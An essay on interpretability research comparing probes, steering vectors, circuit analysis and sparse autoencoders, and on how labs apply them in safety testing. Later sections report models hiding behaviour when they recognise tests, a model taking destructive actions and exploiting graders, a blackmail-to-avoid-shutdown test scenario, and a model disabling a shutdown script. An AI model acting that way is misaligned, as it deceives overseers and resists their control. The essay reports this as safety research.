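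Labour explains the delay up to 2023 better than computing power or access to weights does. The Chinchilla team had the weights and the chips, but manual work still slowed it down. The amount of labour, however, depends on what researchers are trying to interpret. A head or an MLP block that does many jobs takes much longer to explain than a feature with one clear meaning, and adding more people wouldn't have changed that. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah recalled that superposition would have seemed the most important open problem a year earlier. Anthropic had large models of its own, but it traced its first circuits in one of them only after its researchers had found a way to separate the features.

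## Did probes and steering come first because they claim less?

Circuit analysis has a somewhat different goal from probing and steering, so shortages of chips, people and weights may not fully explain why it took longer. A probe succeeds if it predicts a label, and a steering vector succeeds if it shifts the model's behaviour. A circuit analysis must correctly identify how the model computes the behaviour, and one wrong step can invalidate the explanation.

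| Method | What researchers must supply | Test of success | What stays unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | a named concept and examples of it | right labels on new texts | whether the model uses the information, and where it came from |
| Steering vector | a named concept, contrasting texts, a layer and a strength | behaviour moves the intended way | why the push works |
| Circuit | a behaviour, a set of prompts and a list of parts | the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour | behaviour on other prompts |
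| Attribution graph | one prompt and a trained replacement model | changes to the features have the predicted effects | attention patterns and error nodes |

If the size of the claim caused the delay, the delay should shrink when we compare claims of similar size, and most of it does disappear. The modest claim on the bottom-up side is that certain parts matter for a behaviour. Lieberum and colleagues made that claim for 45 parts of Chinchilla in July 2023, three months before the first papers that probed Llama 2 70B. The ambitious claim on the top-down side is an account of how a model computes the direction that a probe reads. Nobody had one for a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023, and in 2026 Pandey still lacked the resources to trace the connections at that size.

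That comparison assumes that each method meets its own standard, which is often doubtful.

### What a probe's accuracy is worth

A probe can be accurate because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes for parts of speech. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe can only learn such tags by memorising them word by word. They then defined

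selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any tags. Restricting the linear probe's weights to rank 10, which limits how much it can memorise, raised selectivity to 33.0 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

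The control also has a weakness, because a probe can memorise a tag for "cat" only if it can recognise "cat", and that information comes from the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the control score depends on the probe alone. Its own probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe tested, though the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Similarly, in Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, perhaps because words are easier to identify in the first layer.

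Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they suspect a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

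A harsher control is to randomise the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that responded to human emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem. Its remedy is to run the whole analysis on *B* randomised copies of the network and calculate

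p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper tested whether probes could tell if film reviews were positive, using BERT, an older language model from Google, and 100 copies of it with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in bad reviews. For parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did better than probes on the random copies.

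The paper also repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's test with places in the world, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The token embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, gave an R² of about 0.45. Randomised layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers improved it slightly. So in this small model, most of the geographic information the probe recovered was already in the embeddings of the names. Gurnee and Tegmark's R² of 0.911 for Llama 2 70B leaves more room for the layers to contribute, but we'd need the score for that model's own embeddings to know how much they did.

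### Steering that goes backwards

Adding a steering vector changes what the model does, which is causal evidence that a probe doesn't provide. But published effects are usually averages. If a vector moves half the answers by +3 and the other half by −1, the average is +1, which looks like a modest success even though half the answers moved in the wrong direction.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual answers. They applied Panickssery and colleagues' method to 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, in chat models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each question, they steered with seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured

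propensity = logit of the answer showing the behaviour − logit of the other answer

They defined steerability as the slope of the line that best fits propensity against strength. A negative slope means the vector does the opposite of what it should. Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half did.

Part of the variation between questions came from the answer format. Models were often easier to steer towards one letter than the other, even though the researchers had balanced the data so that "A" and "B" stood for the behaviour equally often. The favoured letter varied between datasets. Such biases explained much of the variation for some behaviours, but for others most of it remained unexplained.

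Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually kept working when the researchers added instructions to encourage or discourage the behaviour, though less well on average. They transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people steer a model mainly to get behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show. The two models also tended to be steerable on the same datasets, which suggests that the problem comes more from the concepts or the questions than from a particular model.

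### Do circuits meet the higher standard?

Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing sentences with "Mary" recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of whole heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows how much the score depends on the test. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Other reasonable test methods gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

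A circuit's score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. If the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. But if we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Their circuit's scores on single sentences varied enormously, so it matches the model on average but not on many of the sentences.

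Miller and colleagues argue that there often isn't a correct choice, because the test helps to define the task. If researchers replace activations with zeros, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. If they use averages over similar sentences, the averages already lead the model to produce a name, and the circuit only has to determine which one.

Circuits can also fail on slightly different versions of the task they were found on. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, complexity or subject of four standard tasks in three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They found a circuit for each version and tried it on the others. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a given box contains.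 In a 7-billion-parameter model, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

A high score doesn't even show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box questions and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Circuit found using | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
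|---|---|---|
| addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| an equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture scores very well on both tasks, but 98% of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who didn't know the tasks had been mixed would have no reason to suspect it from the scores. Something similar may happen by accident, since *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found two groups of sentence patterns for subject-verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 small had almost nothing in common.

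Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits for the same sentences. After finding one circuit for the task with "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each circuit, run alone, chose the right name every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one valid mechanism among many. They distinguish these alternative circuits from backup heads, which take over only after the model is damaged.

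Their search could switch about 32,500 connections on or off, so it may have assembled a small network that does the task instead of finding the one GPT-2 normally uses. When they removed the first circuit's connections, GPT-2 chose the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though it still had 93% of the second circuit's connections.

Other evidence suggests the differences are partly superficial. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) looked for circuits that copy common and rare tokens in five Pythia models. The circuits differed, but connections found for one group of tokens mostly helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the four groups recovered 99% or more of the full circuit's accuracy. Running the search several times and keeping the connections that recur is therefore a sensible precaution.

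*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains why a circuit with a perfect faithfulness score can still be wrong about how the network works. Suppose that parts A and B both copy the input, and the output is "on" if either part is on. A circuit with only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. They are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help. But the A-only circuit predicts that switching off A will always turn the output off. In the real network, the output stays on if the input is on, because B still copies it. Researchers therefore need to test what a circuit predicts about such changes as well as whether it gives the right answers.

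### Direct comparisons

Sparse autoencoders are the easiest bottom-up tool to compare with probes and steering vectors. Three groups made this comparison in 2025, and the autoencoders generally performed worse.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested concept detection and steering on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts. They trained the supervised methods on 144 short texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

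| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The top-down methods did better at detection than at steering. The linear probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the autoencoder, and asking the model to mention the concept worked far better than any steering vector. The detection scores are less impressive than they look, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 without using the model's activations. Zou and colleagues' linear artificial tomography did badly, but AxBench paired texts at random, which makes that method more likely to find the wrong direction.

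Some of the autoencoder's poor performance came from its labels. The researchers took the concepts from automatic descriptions of its features, and many of those descriptions were shallow or inaccurate. When they used the labelled texts to choose the best feature for each concept, detection rose to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later used labelled data both to select features and to describe them, and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. But relying on labelled data gives up the autoencoder's main advantage, that nobody has to name the concept first.

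Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether adding autoencoder features would help a researcher who already had ordinary probes. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and trained several kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on fresh data. With plenty of examples, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

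The researchers had expected the autoencoder to help more under difficult conditions, since a probe using a few meaningful features should be harder to mislead than one using thousands of raw numbers. It didn't help when they used as few as two training examples, made one answer rare or mislabelled up to half of the examples. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example by being in another language, autoencoder probes often generalised worse than probes on the raw numbers. One such probe, meant to detect the phrase "living room", used eight features, one of which responded to materials for scientific experiments. In a LessWrong post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising early results kept disappearing once they found a stronger baseline.

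At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested probes for harmful requests, also in Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 requests, some with added text meant to bypass the model's safety training, and tested on 3,850 from other sources with unfamiliar text of this kind. The linear probe's AUROC on the test requests was above 0.999. Single autoencoder features couldn't fit the training data, and combinations of about 20 could but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the test requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

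The researchers aren't sure what to conclude. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence for the second possibility. In its tests on artificial data built from known features, autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

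None of these studies compares a probe with a circuit. They test a bottom-up tool on a top-down task, detecting or producing a concept that someone has already named, where probes and steering vectors should have the advantage. Still, circuits built from trained features depend on those features being good, so the failures matter for circuit analysis too.

### The right level of explanation

*Representation Engineering* argues that behaviour such as honesty is best explained by representations spread over many neurons. On this view, a truth direction is neither a smaller claim than a circuit nor an unfinished version of one. Asking which heads produce it is a bit like asking which air molecules make a room warm. There is an answer, but it keeps changing, and we use the temperature to predict whether ice will melt.

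The circuit results of 2026 give this argument more support than it had in 2023. If a small change in wording makes a model use different parts, and several sets of parts can do the same task, then a description of the parts may apply to little beyond the prompts that produced it. A direction that works across many wordings would be a more general finding. DeepMind's probe for harmful requests, for example, kept working on tricks it wasn't trained on. A complete circuit could also be correct without helping anyone understand the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only systems with a handful of interacting parts.

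But physicists accept temperature because they can predict what happens when they change it. Directions have been less reliable for this. AxBench's best detectors were poor at steering, and Tan and colleagues' vectors often pushed answers the wrong way. Even if honesty is a high-level property, the argument about levels doesn't settle whether a particular probe detects honesty or something that usually accompanies it.

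Advocates of bottom-up analysis reply that a probe finds only the concept it was trained to detect. AxBench acknowledges that its supervised methods need the concept in advance. Researchers did not have to suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku was planning a rhyme with "rabbit" to find the feature in Lindsey and colleagues' graph. For researchers who worry about unknown goals or undetected deception, the ability to find something they weren't looking for matters more than a few points of accuracy on a known concept.

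In DeepMind's study, Smith and colleagues inspected autoencoder features and noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests was detecting question marks. In their data, only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other differences before training the final probes, so the autoencoder helped improve the linear probe that beat it. They doubt they would have noticed the problem from linear probes alone. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws without an autoencoder, by looking at the ordinary texts that a linear probe scored highest. This method can show what a probe has learned, but it can't find a concept that nobody has thought to probe for.

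### Tracing the circuit behind a probe

The two approaches can be combined, because a direction found from the top down can be the starting point for tracing a circuit. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) builds attribution graphs that end at a probe instead of at the next token. Each graph explains the probe's score at one layer and position, and the rest of the method is the same as for Haiku. Researchers can therefore study a concept that doesn't appear in the output. For example, if a neutral report quotes an insult and the model continues with "removed", the new graph explains how the model registered the insult, whereas an ordinary graph would explain only why it produced "removed".

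In Gemma 2 2B, they compared the two kinds of graph for the same prompts and removed the features that appeared in only one of them. For toxicity, removing the features found only in the probe's graph cut the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the output's graph changed the next token every time but lowered the score only to 101.8. Detecting toxic language and choosing the next word therefore relied on largely separate features.

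The results for truth are less clear. Removing the probe's own features lowered its score only from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed a quarter of the next tokens. Removing the features that the two graphs shared lowered the score to 2.9. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the truth probe's own features had almost no effect on its score. Palit and colleagues describe the separation as consistent across both models, which overstates the results for truth.

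The most useful result is a list of what the probes respond to. Two features in the first layer carried most of the toxicity signal, one for insults about intelligence and one for slurs and strong swearing. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe was active in 87 of 100 cases and responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect film reviews rather than opinions. A feature for the "reasoning" probe responded to questions that offer two alternatives, such as "formal or casual". It appeared in the graphs for 71 reasoning prompts and no simple recall prompts.

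A feature for place names was one of the truth probe's main signs of falsehood. The training data included false statements about cities and countries, like the ones Marks and Tegmark used, so the probe may partly have learned which kinds of sentence tend to be false in that dataset. A high accuracy score wouldn't reveal this if the test sentences followed the same patterns. Tracing the circuit did, though only in models with about 1 and 2 billion parameters. Researchers would need to train an expensive cross-layer transcoder before they could check a truth probe on a 70-billion-parameter model in the same way.

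## Which methods do laboratories use on their largest models?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoder features on their strongest models, sometimes in the safety tests they run before a release. Published circuit work still comes mostly from smaller or older models, as Anthropic's record since late 2025 shows:

| Date | Method | Model | Status of the model at the time |
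|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | steering vector | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about to be released |
| November 2025 | circuit analysis of attention | Claude 3.5 Haiku | a year old |
| April 2026 | autoencoder features | Claude Mythos Preview | new |
| May 2026 | features and their connections | Claude Haiku 4.5 | small, seven months old |
| July 2026 | Jacobian lens | mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | nine months old |
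| November 2026 | features and other internal readouts | Claude Mythos 5.2 | new |

Methods that find directions therefore still reach new models before circuit analysis does. These methods now include sparse autoencoders, which came out of bottom-up research. Laboratories use them on new models mainly to find directions, without tracing the circuits that connect them.

### Steering and features in safety tests

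When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this "evaluation awareness", after which the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than the steering vector.

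The 8% is rough because the vector only partly suppressed the awareness and may have changed other behaviour too, but it was enough to show that the 0% couldn't be trusted.

Anthropic has since regularly included such analyses in its system cards, which are its reports on tests of new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, it trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card. The features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used gradients to estimate which features influenced a given action, much as in attribution patching.

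Anthropic also monitored activations on a large scale during the model's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. *Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries, describes an automated pipeline that selected features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) and periodically checked samples of the training transcripts.

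Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's internal analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Digital Applied (2026), a company that analysed Anthropic's card for the model, highlights a result from coding exercises with a high risk of the model exploiting the grader. In about 24% of these training episodes, the model showed signs of knowing it was being graded, almost always without writing this down. This knowledge affected how the model presented its work (it added hedges, for example) but not the code itself.

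By November 2026, Anthropic was also scoring how far evaluation awareness affected behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The steering test on Sonnet 4.5 gave a rough estimate of this effect.

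### Probes and steering in products

Probes are the method most used in everyday practice because they add almost no computation to running a model. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that their work had led to the use of probes that detect misuse in the public versions of Gemini. One difficulty was that probes trained on short texts often failed on very long ones. The same month, Anthropic described a two-stage filter in which a probe on Claude's activations screens every exchange, and a classifier that needs more computation examines the exchanges the probe flags.

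Steering has gone less smoothly in products. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced a safeguard, hidden from users, against using the model to develop rival frontier models. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a personal wiki's summary of the system card, lists steering vectors among the ways to limit the model's ability on such tasks, along with prompt changes and a light form of fine-tuning. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours, after a strong public reaction. The affected requests now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that an earlier version described the initial safeguards.

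New steering methods still often start on small models, even at the large laboratories. In August 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced "persona vectors" for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and tested them on open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their system generates instructions that encourage or discourage a trait from a description of it. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two kinds of instructions. The researchers used these vectors to track changes in a model's character and to reduce unwanted changes during fine-tuning.

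### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates the residual stream at a middle layer into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce, now or later. The method needs neither a concept that someone has already named, as a steering vector does, nor the compute-heavy training of an autoencoder.

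The method relies on a Jacobian, a matrix of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final layer's residual stream would change if each number at an earlier layer changed slightly. The researchers calculate

J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

where h_l(t) is the stream at layer *l* and position *t*, and t′ is the same position or a later one. They average over positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling the model's training text. A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general disposition to say a word with whatever it happens to be doing on that prompt. The result is one matrix per layer, and the readout is

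scores = softmax(W_U norm(J(l) h_l))

where W_U is the matrix that turns the final stream into scores for tokens, norm is the usual normalisation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(l) and applies W_U directly. This works in late layers but often fails in earlier ones, where the model may store the same information along different directions. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and W_U takes the score for "orange" from the first and the score for "wall" from the second. If the stream at an early layer is (0, 3) and later layers swap the two dimensions, the logit lens scores "orange" 0 and "wall" 3. The Jacobian lens applies the swap first, gets (3, 0), and ranks "orange" first.

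In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in the readout at several layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven".

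The researchers also used the lens to change the model's output. The lens gives each token a direction, which they can add to the stream like any steering vector. They asked the model to think of a sport and name it. When they replaced the "Soccer" component of the stream with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

To test how much these directions matter, the researchers made ordinary concept vectors from averages of activations and split each into a combination of up to 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. But when they used it to replace the item the model had selected, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder scaled to the same size.

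This result is partly due to the design, since the researchers chose the lens directions for their effect on words. It still suggests one reason a good probe can make a poor steering vector. A probe can read the other 93% of the concept vector, which has little effect on what the model reports.

The lens shares features with both families of methods. As with an autoencoder, researchers don't name a concept in advance or collect labelled examples, so they can find something they weren't looking for. In safety tests of Claude, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout when the model seemed to recognise a test, and removing the directions for those words could bring out bad behaviour that had been hidden. But like top-down methods, the lens produces directions for reading and steering. It shows that "nine" is present, but not which heads and MLP blocks squared the 3.

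The vocabulary also limits what the basic lens can show, because each direction stands for a single token and many concepts need more than one. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. In October 2026, Anthropic released an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. Anyone can use a demonstration on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

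The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the findings with Lindsey before publication, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions.

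### Circuit work on smaller Claude models

In November 2025, two months after the steering test on Sonnet 4.5, researchers at Anthropic published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds answers. They wrote 129 two-option questions, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

That is about the score guessing would give. A model that reliably chose the wrong option would score close to zero, so whatever was happening made the model choose wrongly only about half the time.

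The researchers considered three explanations, using what was already known about multiple-choice questions from the Chinchilla study and later work:

1. Haiku might believe the wrong answer in this context. But the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases.
2. Attention heads might fetch the right answer as usual, and a later part of the model might reverse it. But the heads often attended to the wrong option, so the problem came earlier.
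3. Something might interfere with the heads' attention. The evidence supported this one.

Normally, a feature for "an answer is needed" in an attention head's query matches "correct answer" features in the keys. When the harmful sentence is added, the query also contains a feature for refusing and offering an alternative, which lowers attention to text with "harm detection" features. This competes with the normal match, and the wrong option often gets slightly more attention.

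Subtracting the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Making the wrong option look more harmful to the model also raised accuracy, to 81%. But suppressing the harm detection feature on the right option didn't work consistently, so the account is incomplete, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary.

The study explains why heads attended where they did, which the attribution graphs of March 2025 left out. A steering vector alone might have restored the right answers, but the circuit analysis also showed that Haiku still represented the right answer and where the process went wrong.

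By May 2026, researchers at Anthropic were using connections between features to choose what to steer. They describe two features that both respond to "green". When the question was about the colour of grass, suppressing the first changed the model's answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature's connections led mainly to features for programmers' colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

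The researchers took into account how often the features are active together, to avoid connections that exist in the weights but do nothing in practice. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar features and asked it to rank which would change a model's answer. Adding the connections modestly improved its score on this small test, from 0.446 to 0.355, where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5.

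The researchers also tried the method on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test scenario where an AI assistant could use evidence of an affair to blackmail someone and avoid being shut down. Haiku usually recognised the test and refused. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections suggesting that the model would act on the feeling, and only that one made Haiku blackmail the person when they added it.

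### Two laboratories change their priorities

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues now favour choosing a concrete safety problem, finding a task that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first. They call this "pragmatic interpretability".

Their reasons are rapid progress in AI and disappointment with some of their own research. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging progress by how accurately a few features could reconstruct activations, but they couldn't say what a smaller reconstruction error would allow anyone to do. They learned more from practical tests, including those in which ordinary probes beat autoencoders.

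The team investigated one of their examples without examining the model's internals. In this experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Methods that examine activations took a lot of resources to apply to such a large model, so the team first read its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown came first, it always complied.

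Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of networks fully. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at different levels of abstraction.

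Lindsey's reasons concern urgency more than failed methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If people can learn less from what a model writes, they need to look inside it more. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models behaved badly, and the explanation often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

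Neither statement shows that full reverse engineering is impossible. Nanda told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the most ambitious version is probably dead. But the DeepMind team as a whole says it can't rule out success with more time and investment, and doesn't think all such work should stop.

### The case for full reverse engineering

Some researchers think the change of priorities is a mistake. According to one reply to the DeepMind statement, nobody could have planned the most important scientific breakthroughs around their uses. The reply gives the hypothetical example of Newton or Darwin limiting themselves to plans that would pay off within ten years. The DeepMind team concedes that open-ended research may produce the most important insights, but says researchers find it so attractive that they already do too much of it.

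*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a different objection. Looking inside a model takes extra work, but under the pragmatic approach it has to outperform methods that avoid that work. Researchers then keep the methods that score well, which may not be the ones that produce understanding. The essay's example is natural language autoencoders, a recent method in which Anthropic trains Claude to translate its own activations into text. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text, and the text may describe thoughts the model never had.

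OpenAI has tried to make full explanation easier by changing how models are trained. In November 2025, its researchers described small transformers trained so that nearly all their weights are zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. They removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on a simple task. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar general ability.

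In one task, the model must close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string. Because the researchers study the trained model itself, they avoid a transcoder's reconstruction errors.

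However, these sparse models take far more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. OpenAI's are much weaker than any current product. The researchers have also tried to interpret an ordinary model by linking a sparse one to it, but this work is at an early stage.

Goodfire hopes to avoid that cost by studying the neurons of ordinary models. Cammarata wants AI agents to run many experiments on how neurons and circuits work together. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership.
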